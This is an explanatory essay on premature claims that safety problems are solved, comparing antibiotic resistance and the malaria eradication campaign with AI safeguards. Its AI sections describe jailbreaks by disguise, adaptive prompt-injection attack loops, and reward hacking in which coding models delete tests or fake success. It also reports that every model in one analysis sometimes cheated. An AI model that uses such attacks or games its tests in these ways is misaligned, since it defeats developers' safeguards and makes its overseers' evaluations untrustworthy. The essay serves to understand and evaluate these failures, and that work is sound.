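# Premature claims that a safety problem is solved, from antibiotics and malaria to AI

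## What it means to call a safety problem solved

A claim that a safety problem is solved is premature when the evidence does not yet support it, or when the success depends on work that people are about to stop. Public health has a long record of such claims. Penicillin-resistant bacteria spread within a few years of the drug's arrival, and malaria returned to countries that had nearly eliminated it. Smallpox did not return after its eradication, so the word "solved" is sometimes accurate. In recent years, developers and journalists have made comparable claims about artificial intelligence (AI), for instance that attackers can no longer trick a particular model into doing harm.

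Many safety problems stay solved because their cause does not respond to the solution. For example, the load on a bridge stays much the same whatever engineers do to strengthen it. Bacteria and criminals are harder to plan for because a defence affects which bacteria survive and what criminals try next.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Epidemiologists use several terms where everyday speech uses "solved". In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle gives the standard definitions, which came out of the 1997 Dahlem Workshop on the science of eradication. *Control* means that deliberate effort has reduced a disease to a locally acceptable level; Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease. *Elimination* means that such effort has ended local transmission in one region, as with measles. *Eradication* means that there are permanently no cases anywhere in the world,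 as with smallpox. For anyone setting a budget, the important difference is that the work must continue after control or elimination and can stop only after eradication.

Elimination is less secure than the word suggests, because an infected traveller can bring the disease back. *How absolute is zero?* identifies a 1982 conference report as apparently the first official text to separate elimination from eradication. That report called elimination "reversible by importation of infection from other areas".

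Health agencies have since used these terms more loosely. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) found nine kinds of official goal covering 27 infectious conditions. Six of the nine were only control by the 1997 definitions, including the popular "elimination as a public health problem". Leprosy met that goal worldwide in 2000. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the threshold as less than one case in 10,000 people, so a country of 100 million could have met it with more than 9,000 cases. The current global target for leprosy, which Khawar and colleagues list for 2030, still allows 62,500 new cases.

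The loose wording helps raise money, because politicians and donors will pay for elimination more readily than for another decade of control. It also carries a risk, which *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* describes for a group of tropical diseases. Its models indicate that health workers must keep intervening just to hold disease at the levels they have reached, and the experience with leprosy suggests that if they relax when they hear "elimination", progress will stall or the disease will rebound.

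### Terms for AI failures

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. Such measures are called *safeguards*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a user might ask for the same facts as notes for a character in a spy thriller. A model can refuse every plain request and still comply with disguised ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates ordinary safety testing, in which testers give the model the dangerous request plainly, from jailbreak testing, in which they disguise the request and measure how far the model's safe behaviour degrades.

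*Misuse* means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. For example, the news agency AAP reported that criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are one route to misuse, but people can also misuse a model that has no safeguards to bypass.

*Reward hacking* happens when an AI system scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It doesn't involve an ill-meaning user. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists known equivalents for AI that writes software: deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the test inputs, or quitting early with a signal that reports success. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, whether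 a trick or an honest solution. Every model in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attempted to cheat some of the time, though AISI uses "cheat" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent that changes in response to the defence, such as a user who rewords a refused request until some wording works. The opponent does not need to have a mind. A population of bacteria is an adaptive adversary because a drug kills the vulnerable ones and leaves the others to multiply. A training process that keeps whatever behaviour scores well is another example.

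A *static test*, by contrast, runs a defence against a fixed set of known attacks that were not designed with that defence in mind. For example, a developer might test a new filter on a list of jailbreaks from the year before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that reusing such lists had become common practice in research on defences for language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a fixed set allows repeatable comparison between systems, while an open-ended search for weaknesses is better at discovering failures but cannot by itself show how common they are. Developers go wrong when they take a good score on the fixed set as proof that the defence will stop attacks outside it.

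Under these terms, "solved" is as ambiguous for AI as it is for leprosy. A developer who calls jailbreaks solved may mean that they are under control, with successful ones rare enough to tolerate as long as staff keep watching for new ones. The developer may instead mean something closer to elimination, that nobody can jailbreak one particular product to get help with, say, biological weapons. As with measles, the danger can still come from elsewhere, such as another company's model. The counterpart of eradication would be that the attack no longer works on any model anywhere and everyone can remove the safeguards. Few people would claim this outright, but a reader who hears "solved" may well act as if that were the claim.

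### Three ways a claim of success fails

Some claims that a safety problem is solved are wrong from the start, because the test behind them was too weak to detect the failure. Others are true until the adversary changes or until people stop the work that kept them true.

It is not always obvious whether a claim failed because the test was weak or because the adversary changed. A released model stays the same unless its developer updates it, so a prompt that jailbreaks it in December would have jailbroken it in January. In that narrow sense, every jailbreak was there all along. It is fairer to call the test weak only if a careful tester could have found the failure with the methods and resources available on the day of the claim. If the failure needed something that did not yet exist, such as a new mutation or a new attack technique, then the adversary changed.

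Withdrawn effort is the least dramatic explanation and, judging by malaria, may be the most common. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviews 75 cases from 61 countries in which malaria had fallen under control measures and then risen again. Published accounts attributed 68 of the 75 at least partly to a weakened control programme, and only 24 to drug or insecticide resistance. The causes overlap, and 44 cases were also linked to conditions that had become more favourable to malaria, such as migration or weather. Most of these accounts merely assert a cause, and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with detailed analysis. Among those 45, the ratio of weakened programmes to technical problems such as resistance was even higher, at 27 to three.

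Malaria can return after control work stops, even if the parasite has not evolved. Spraying houses suppresses transmission but leaves in place the climate, mosquito species and poverty that let the disease spread, so when spraying stops, cases climb back towards the level those conditions support. Cohen and colleagues recount that after Mauritius was formally certified as having eliminated malaria, the authorities stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control. A natural disaster then set off the disease's return.

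### How a rare variant takes over

When the adversary does change, the change can be invisible for most of its course. Suppose that one microbe in a million can survive a drug, and that under treatment the resistant microbes multiply twice as fast as the rest. The drug is then a *selection pressure*, a condition under which some variants survive or spread more than others. The odds of picking a resistant microbe rather than a vulnerable one start at 1 to 999,999 and double with each generation:

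odds after n generations = 2ⁿ / 999,999

After ten generations, the ratio of resistant to susceptible microbes has grown about a thousandfold, but the resistant share is still only 0.1%. A laboratory that can detect resistance only at 1% of the population or more would first find it in the fourteenth generation. By the twentieth, the ratio has grown more than a millionfold and resistant microbes make up 51% of the population. Five generations later, they make up 97%.

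The total count can mislead even more than the share. For example, an infection might begin with a billion microbes, 1,000 of them resistant to a drug. If the drug halves the number of vulnerable microbes each generation while the number of resistant ones stays constant, about 950 vulnerable microbes remain after 20 generations, alongside the 1,000 resistant ones. The population has fallen by 99.9998%, which looks like success, but the drug has almost nothing left that it can kill. The patient's immune system might eliminate the remaining microbes. If it doesn't, or if they spread to another person first, the next infection begins with about one in two microbes resistant instead of one in a million.

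Even if only one microbe in a billion were resistant at the start, a thousand times fewer, the takeover would need only ten more generations. Real populations are messier, since resistant microbes often grow more slowly and doses vary, but the arithmetic explains how an honest observer can report success while resistance is still spreading.

### Why a short test misses what a patient attacker finds

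Tests of AI safeguards run into a different piece of arithmetic. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success and may well report that the safeguard holds. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would have needed about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of catching the weakness.

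Developers rarely test a model on anywhere near as many queries as it will receive in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in public use. In a small experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model. When they tried each request once, none got a harmful answer. When they tried each request 100 times, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them. The result depends on the judge, and was 100% with a cruder one that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases.

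The same calculation applies to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The headline was based on 129 test scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Anthropic's model Opus 5. If each scenario counts as one independent try, an attack that works once in 1,000 tries would have an 88% chance of failing in all 129. The article also reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The previous model's rate was 5.5%, so this was a real improvement and a good result for control.

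Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. For an earlier model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some targets are much harder than others and many attempts resemble ones that have already failed.

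An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, so someone who spins the dials at random 30 times has about a 3% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 30 tries are always enough, because the attacker can solve one dial at a time. A partial answer from a chatbot, or a refusal that reveals which word triggered it, can give an attacker similar feedback. Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the responses and uses the scores to choose the next prompts. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of attacks in a static test, but both failed more than 95% of the time against an automated search of this kind.

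The probability p therefore depends on both the attack and the defence, so a tester who has measured it for one attack knows little about its value for another. Jones and colleagues can forecast rare failures fairly well from small samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But they assumed that attackers do not adapt. The software developer Willison (2026) had the same reservation about 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, which he thought gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. If those attempts were independent, they would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,000 for attackers like those who took part, but the rate could be much higher for better attackers.

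## Antibiotics: how bacteria overtook each new drug

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying, and their success gave rise to a famous claim of victory. There is no good evidence that William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, made that claim, though writers on drug resistance have often quoted him as announcing that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases". Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspaper archives, medical databases, digitised books and congressional records for his name together with phrases such as "won the war". They also reviewed his testimony to Congress from 1966 to 1970. The only publication they found that cited a speech was a 1994 bestseller, which referred to Stewart's 1967 address to state health officers. In the surviving text of that address, he told the officers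 that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field".

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake traced the story to a 1989 conference on emerging viruses, which Stewart did not attend. One of the organisers later cited a person who had heard only second-hand about a speech at Johns Hopkins University. In a 1968 speech there, now in the university's archive, Stewart argued that public health needed a broader purpose than fighting microbes, but added that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be required". Journalists left out the qualification, put quotation marks around words he had not used and said he had given the speech to Congress. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* (2012) still gives the line as fact.

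Other people made claims of this kind, though often with limits that later writers omit. The immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet, a Nobel laureate, and his colleague David White wrote of a "virtual absence of serious infectious disease today", but they meant in "the affluent West". Salmon, Karani and Thomas (2026), in *Novel interventions for the prevention and control of communicable diseases*, think it not entirely fair that this passage has come to represent the period's optimism. Burnet and White also forecast that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull", but the fuller quotation in *Emerging infectious diseases* shows that they were assuming "no major catastrophes", and HIV soon proved to be one. Hinman (1965), in a presidential address to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, spoke of the "virtual elimination" of many epidemic diseases, again only in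 industrialised nations.

*Infectious Diseases in the 21st Century* (2009) quotes Robert Petersdorf, a leading infectious disease physician, as saying in the late 1970s that he could not conceive of a need for 309 more specialists in his own field "unless they spend their time culturing each other". Research funding had already shifted toward other fields. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health more than doubled between 1970 and 1975, while funding for infectious disease research grew by just 20%, according to a 1991 Business Week article that Spellberg and Taylor-Blake quote.

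### How resistance arises and spreads

Some bacteria could destroy penicillin before any patient had received an infusion of it. In 1940, the Oxford biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain reported that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, makes an enzyme that breaks the drug down. *A Brief History of Antimicrobial Resistance* (Hunt and Kates, 2024) describes two other defences: bacteria can alter the cell wall that a drug attacks, or pump the drug back out. Hunt and Kates consider resistance entirely predictable, because many antibiotics come from microbes that have long competed with bacteria in nature.

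A bacterium can become resistant to an antibiotic through a mutation, a change in its DNA. In the 1940s, the geneticist Milislav Demerec showed that these mutations arise by chance, not because of the drug. They often arise before the patient takes the first dose, and the drug then selects for them.

Doctors can exploit the rarity of such mutations by giving two drugs at once. Suppose one microbe in a million resists the first drug, one in a million resists the second, and the two mutations are independent. Only one microbe in a trillion then resists both, so an infection of a billion microbes has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing such a microbe at the start. Tuberculosis bacteria quickly became resistant to streptomycin and isoniazid when doctors used either alone, which is why treatment now combines several drugs. Three-drug combinations have also let doctors suppress HIV durably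 since the mid-1990s.

Drug combinations can fail too, especially when treatment is patchy. Researchers once hoped that resistance would make tuberculosis bacteria too weak to spread, but patients passed resistant strains on to other people. Hunt and Kates report that by 2012 nearly 4% of new tuberculosis infections were resistant to both of the most important drugs. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia the figure was as high as 20%.

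Many bacteria can become resistant without a mutation of their own. They carry *plasmids*, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome, and can pass copies to their neighbours, sometimes across species. A single plasmid can hold resistance genes for several drugs, so a microbe can acquire all the defences in one step, which undermines the calculation for combinations. Treatment with one drug can also spread resistance to others that the patient has never taken. Hunt and Kates cite a 1976 study that found resistance plasmids spreading between chickens and from chickens to people.

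Doses too weak to kill all the bacteria speed up the evolution of resistance. Suppose a drug concentration of 1 kills ordinary bacteria, one mutation lets a bacterium survive up to 4, and a second mutation raises the limit to 16. A concentration of 10 kills both the ordinary bacteria and the single mutants. A concentration of 2 kills only the ordinary ones, so the single mutants multiply until one of them gains the second mutation. Its descendants can then survive the concentration of 10 that would have killed the single mutants.

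### Penicillin, methicillin and *Staphylococcus aureus*

*Staphylococcus aureus* lives harmlessly on many people but can kill when it gets into a wound or the blood. In February 1941, a team at Oxford gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a police officer with a severe staphylococcal infection. He improved rapidly, but the team had run out of the drug by the fifth day, and he died in March. Their main problem was making enough penicillin.

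Harlan Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for the research group AI Impacts, dates the first observed penicillin-resistant *S. aureus* infections to clinical trials in 1942. Hospitals began using penicillin widely on civilians in 1945. Within a few years, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant, although resistant strains were still rare elsewhere. Resistant strains caused deaths around the world in the 1950s and began to appear outside hospitals. By the late 1960s, more than four in five *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in and outside hospitals.

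Penicillin cured enough patients in the late 1940s to give people good reason to be impressed, but anyone who tested staphylococci from hospital patients could see that the drug was becoming less effective against them. Few people looked for resistance outside hospitals, and Harlan Stewart found no study from before 1957 that measured resistant strains there. Later optimists had less excuse, because specialists widely knew by then that *S. aureus* could resist penicillin.

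Chemists responded by altering the penicillin molecule so that the bacterial enzyme could not easily break it. The result, methicillin, came into use around 1959. In 1961, the British bacteriologist Mary Barber published a paper on staphylococci that resisted it. These strains had a gene for a changed version of a protein that builds the cell wall, and methicillin binds poorly to that version. The same change protects them against most other drugs related to penicillin.

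Methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, or MRSA, has since become one of the deadliest resistant bacteria. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that its resistance caused 57,200 deaths in 1990 and 130,000 in 2021, a larger increase than for any other combination of bacterium and drug they studied. Deaths more than doubled while the world's population grew by only about half. In the European Union, however, the rate of MRSA bloodstream infections fell between 2019 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Drug-Resistant Bloodstream Infections Show Uneven Progress*.

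### Fleming's warning and the unfinished course

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in 1945. Once anyone could buy the drug in a shop, he said, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant. The German physician Paul Ehrlich had already described in 1907 how the parasites that cause sleeping sickness could become resistant to arsenic compounds and pass the trait on.

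Some of Fleming's contemporaries were less worried. Harlan Stewart quotes a physician who argued in 1944 that penicillin posed less danger than older drugs because it was too difficult for patients to treat themselves with it. That protection ended in 1951, when oral penicillin went on sale. In 1948, the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could become sensitive again after contact with sensitive strains. She concluded that scientists should reconsider the prediction that all staphylococci would soon be resistant. She was right that resistance is not always permanent, but the share of resistant staphylococci kept rising for another two decades.

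Doctors later told patients to finish the course even if they felt better. The usual reasoning is that stopping early leaves the hardiest bacteria alive to multiply. Harlan Stewart treats Fleming's point about underdosing as settled, but that point is about taking too little of a drug at a time, which differs from taking a full dose for fewer days. In 2017, Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that there was little evidence that stopping early breeds resistance in most common infections, and that unnecessarily long courses might increase resistance.

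The case for shorter courses rests largely on bacteria that are not causing the illness. When a patient takes an antibiotic for a chest infection, the drug also reaches the *E. coli* in the gut and the staphylococci on the skin. It kills the sensitive ones, and every extra day of treatment gives resistant ones more time to take their place. The resistant bacteria may cause an infection months later, or pass their plasmids to a more dangerous species. Fleming had illustrated his warning with a man who undertreats a streptococcal sore throat and infects his wife with resistant bacteria, but *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the usual cause of such sore throats, has still not become resistant to penicillin.

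Tuberculosis fits the traditional rule much better. The bacteria that cause the disease are the ones likely to mutate, and Hunt and Kates note that resistance develops in patients who receive partial or sporadic treatment. The same is true of HIV. Whether short courses breed resistance therefore depends on the infection. For each one, researchers need to find the shortest course that reliably cures it, because stopping sooner can bring back the illness whether or not it breeds resistance.

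### Penicillin in shops and in animal feed

In the 1940s, manufacturers put penicillin into snuff, lozenges, lipstick and toothpaste, all of which could expose bacteria to weak doses. The British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists, who all agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous. Parliament then passed the Penicillin Act of 1947 to control sales. One member objected that it was "a novel step" to restrict a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. By 1953 the United States had also made antibiotics available only on prescription, partly because of concern about resistance.

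These rules addressed the danger that Fleming had described. But in 1949, researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make farm animals grow faster. American farmers began adding them to feed, and the US government licensed the practice in 1951. In 1953, Parliament amended its law to let British farmers do the same. According to Harlan Stewart, members seem to have known that this could increase resistance, and one asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs".

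Growth promotion requires much less of the drug than treating an infection does, so it exposes large numbers of bacteria to the weak doses that favour resistance. In 1969, sixteen years after Parliament's decision, the Swann report, commissioned by the British government, concluded that medicated feed was contributing to resistance and recommended a partial ban. Harlan Stewart thinks this response was quick enough to avoid the worst outcome, because resistance builds up slowly. But plasmids that spread during those years did not disappear when the rules changed, and farm use remains large. Hunt and Kates report that in 2021 about 54% of the 11 million kilograms of antimicrobials sold for US farm animals belonged to classes important in human medicine.

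### Why new drugs hid the problem

Resistance did not look like a crisis in the 1950s, because doctors could usually switch to a newer drug when penicillin failed. Companies were finding new drugs in soil microbes and making others by modifying known compounds. Harlan Stewart describes research interest in resistance as even lower in the 1950s than in the 1940s, possibly because people expected drug discovery to outpace resistance.

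A simplified example shows how this could mislead people. If every antibiotic works for ten years and a new one arrives every five, doctors always have two working drugs, and the share of patients they cure stays high even though every drug eventually fails. If the interval between new drugs then stretches to 20 years, patients do as well as before for the first ten years after each arrival, but for the next ten, doctors have nothing that works. This happens because new drugs no longer arrive in time to replace the failed ones, even though the bacteria are no better at evolving than before.

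Discovery of new antibiotics began to slow in the late 1960s, and research and press coverage of resistance rose sharply at about the same time. The magazine *Look* used the word "superbug" in 1966. Hunt and Kates attribute the slowdown partly to economics. As cancer and heart disease replaced infections as the main causes of death in rich countries, drug companies could expect smaller profits from antibiotics. A course of antibiotics lasts days or weeks, whereas people may take heart medicines for the rest of their lives. The specialised drugs that companies did develop against resistant bacteria were too expensive for many patients in poorer countries.

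### Stewardship and reserve drugs

With fewer replacements on the way, doctors have had to make existing drugs last. *Antibiotic stewardship* means prescribing antibiotics only when they are likely to help, choosing a drug that affects as few other bacteria as possible, and stopping when further treatment brings no benefit. Mary Barber ran what appear to have been the first trials of restricted antibiotic use in a hospital, but few people took notice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that close to half of antibiotic use outside US hospitals is still unnecessary or otherwise inappropriate, according to figures cited by Harlan Stewart.

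Stewardship also means holding some drugs back. Hospitals normally keep carbapenems, a powerful group of antibiotics, for serious infections that resist the usual treatments. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) quotes a World Health Organization (WHO) official as saying that when carbapenems also fail, doctors are left with a few last-resort drugs that are often expensive and not available in every country. Holding a drug back slows the spread of resistance to it, but it also limits sales, which gives companies less reason to develop new antibiotics.

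Lower antibiotic use alone may prevent only a small share of deaths from resistance. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compared antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries, using more than 30 million bacterial samples from 2000 to 2018. It estimated that 10% less use would mean 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year. That is about 3% of the deaths that Naghavi and colleagues attribute to resistance, and 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. Because the study compares whole countries, it cannot establish what would happen if a particular country cut its use, but it suggests that restrictions could do more harm than good where many people already struggle to get antibiotics.

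More governments have written plans against antimicrobial resistance than have fully carried them out. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have national plans, up from 79 in 2017. Only 22% of countries say they have both funded and fully implemented theirs, and only 63% have guidelines on the appropriate use of antimicrobials.

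### How much ground antibiotics have lost

About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to WHO's latest global surveillance report, from October 2025. AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) notes that the report drew on more than 23 million infections in 104 countries, and that the share was one in three for urinary tract infections. AMR Insights' *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) puts the share at up to one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean and one in five in Africa. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug pairs WHO monitors.

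These percentages are less certain where laboratories are scarce. If doctors send samples only from patients whose first treatment has failed, the results overstate resistance among patients in general. If nobody tests, resistance can spread unnoticed. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) quotes a WHO official as saying that in more than one in four countries, even the best-equipped laboratory cannot test for resistance in the monitored bacteria.

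In Europe, where surveillance is better, the worst trend involves *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections. The EU had aimed for a 5% fall in bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant strains, but Global Issues reports an estimated 72% rise between 2019 and 2025. Resistance varies greatly across the continent. In ten of the 43 countries that sent WHO data, at least half of the *Klebsiella* bacteria resisted carbapenems, according to Kommersant's *ВОЗ выразила беспокойство из-за роста заражений супербактерией в ЕС* (2026), while in some others the share was below 1%. Hospitals have had more success with resistant *Acinetobacter*, which also spreads on their wards. The estimated rate of bloodstream infections it causes has almost halved since 2021, when it was unusually high during the COVID-19 pandemic.

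Naghavi and colleagues estimate that 4.71 million people who died with resistant bacterial infections in 2021, the year of the newest global estimates, would have survived without the infection. They estimate that 1.14 million of them, or about 24%, would have survived the same infection if antibiotics had worked against it. Both numbers come from statistical models that also cover countries without their own data, and they may be too low for some patients. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than in earlier model estimates. For the United States, IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026) gives a CDC estimate of 50,800 deaths a year.

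Alarming forecasts need the same scrutiny as optimistic ones. In 2014, a review for the British government projected ten million deaths a year from drug resistance by 2050, which other scientists criticised. Naghavi and colleagues now forecast far fewer, 1.91 million deaths attributable to bacterial resistance in 2050, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the older one also included malaria and HIV. The newer figure would still be a rise of about two-thirds from 2021.

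Despite these losses, antibiotics still save many lives. Crawford (2019) notes that deaths from infectious disease in the United States have fallen by more than 90% since 1900. Clean water, better living conditions and vaccines account for much of that decline, but resistance has not reversed it. Penicillin still cures syphilis and streptococcal sore throats. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer children caught serious infections, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

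Many people still die because they cannot get antibiotics that would work. In 2019, bacterial infections killed about 8.9 million people, and resistance caused 1.27 million of those deaths, or one in seven. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better treatment of severe infections and wider access to suitable antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, and that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, would prevent about 11 million.

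## The malaria eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969 and the disease's return

*Anopheles* mosquitoes spread the *Plasmodium* parasites that cause malaria from person to person. In 1955 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set its policy, approved a campaign to eradicate the disease by spraying the insecticide DDT inside houses. The campaign helped free much of Europe and parts of Asia and the Americas from malaria. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that many countries could not eliminate malaria any time soon. Over the next decade the disease surged in several places that had nearly eliminated it.

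### The plan to spray and then stop

Before DDT, malariologists mostly relied on measures suited to the local mosquitoes, such as draining the pools where a particular species bred. This work was slow and had no end date. The malariologist Mark Boyd wrote in 1939 that "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy" (quoted in Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*).

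DDT made a short campaign look possible. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after they bite, and a coat of DDT kept killing them for six months to a year. The older insecticide, pyrethrum, needed a fresh coat every week. Trials in Greece suggested that after a few years without transmission, health workers could stop spraying and malaria would not necessarily return. Mosquitoes are born without the parasite and can get it only from an infected person. If nobody in a district carries the parasite, the mosquitoes can come back without bringing malaria.

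The first bad news came from Greece, where mosquitoes began to survive DDT in 1951. The campaign's planners therefore knew about resistance from the start and treated it as a reason to hurry. According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014), the planners judged from the Greek experience that five years of spraying would be enough to break transmission, and that spraying for longer would raise the risk of resistance.

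Supporters also argued that eradication would cost less than control in the long run, because the spending would end. Critics at the 1955 Assembly doubted that the plan could work in places with poor roads and no public health service. They also worried that a campaign that failed halfway could leave people more vulnerable than before. People who catch malaria repeatedly become partly immune, but they lose this protection after some years without infection.

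WHO's experts divided the work in each country into four phases. In the *preparatory phase*, the government set up a national malaria service. In the *attack phase*, its teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas. In the *consolidation phase*, they stopped spraying, tested people's blood for parasites and dealt with each remaining case before it could spread. After three years with no local cases, the area entered the *maintenance phase*, in which the ordinary health service was to take over and watch for imported cases until the whole world was free of malaria. WHO called success in a single country "eradication", though it is now called "elimination".

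Managers asked for a precise rule on when to stop spraying. The experts first gave a threshold of 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people and later tightened it to 0.1. Under the stricter rule, a country of ten million people could stop with almost 1,000 cases a year still occurring, so eradication then depended on finding those cases. Yet Nájera and colleagues write that in the mid-1950s, despite wide experience with DDT, nobody had a clear idea of how to organise surveillance that could detect the last cases. The experts meant managers to weigh the thresholds against the capacity of local services, but managers quickly adopted them as the signal to stop spraying.

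The campaign left little room for local judgement. International money went only to countries that accepted WHO's methods, and many programmes gave up drainage and other older measures. At first, WHO's planners thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary. A regional director of the UN children's fund, UNICEF, told its board in 1955 that control was "a primitive technique" and that eradication would take four or five years, followed by three years of consolidation. The campaign also depended heavily on money from the United States, which supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria account and stopped contributing in 1963.

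### Macdonald's model and why the plan looked sound

The theoretical case for the plan came from the malariologist George Macdonald, who argued in papers of 1952 and 1956 that transmission depends above all on how long mosquitoes live. A mosquito that bites an infected person cannot pass the parasite on at once, because the parasite first needs n days to mature inside it. If the mosquito has a chance p of surviving each day, its chance of surviving all n days is pⁿ. It then lives for another 1/(−ln p) days on average, during which it can infect people. Transmission is therefore proportional to

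pⁿ / (−ln p)

Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016), in *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, give the full formula:

V = m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person and a is the number of times each mosquito bites a human per day. The factor a appears twice because a mosquito must bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on. V, the *vectorial capacity*, is the number of potentially infectious bites that eventually result from mosquitoes biting one infectious person on one day.

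Suppose that the parasite needs ten days to mature and that DDT lowers a mosquito's daily chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.7. The mosquito's chance of living through the ten days falls from 35% to 3%, about a twelvefold drop. If it does survive them, its average remaining life falls from 9.5 days to 2.8, a further drop of about 3.4-fold. Together, these cut transmission about 42-fold. To achieve the same by destroying breeding sites, a government would have to eliminate almost 98% of the mosquitoes, because transmission falls only in proportion to their number. Later work suggests that Macdonald underestimated the benefit of DDT. *Adult vector control, mosquito ecology and malaria transmission* points out that mosquitoes that die young also lay fewer eggs.

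Suppose each case of malaria leads to 20 others when nobody sprays. A 42-fold cut reduces the 20 to about 0.5, so each round of infections is half the size of the last, and 1,000 cases fall to about one after ten rounds. If spraying then stops with one case left and the mosquitoes recover, each case leads to 20 others again, and that one case can become 8,000 in three rounds.

A small share of mosquitoes that survive spraying can also keep malaria spreading. If a tenth of the mosquitoes resist DDT and still have a 0.9 chance of surviving each day, transmission falls only about eightfold. Each case then leads to 2.4 others, even though teams are spraying every house. The result is the same if that tenth rest outdoors or in houses teams have missed. In the mid-1960s, researchers confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding contact with the insecticide. As with resistant bacteria,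 the survivors breed, so their share tends to grow.

Macdonald's formula correctly identified the mosquito's chance of survival as the best target. But the formula takes that chance as an input, so it could not predict whether a government's spraying teams would keep it low in every village for as long as necessary. Brady and colleagues note that the analysis was used to justify expanding the spraying before anyone knew whether eradication was technically or financially achievable.

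### The exclusion of most of Africa

The calculation is much less favourable where transmission is intense. If each case would otherwise lead to 200 others, a 42-fold cut still leaves each case leading to almost five, so spraying alone cannot end transmission. Parts of tropical Africa had some of the most intense malaria in the world, and it was obvious at the 1955 Assembly that nobody knew how to deal with it.

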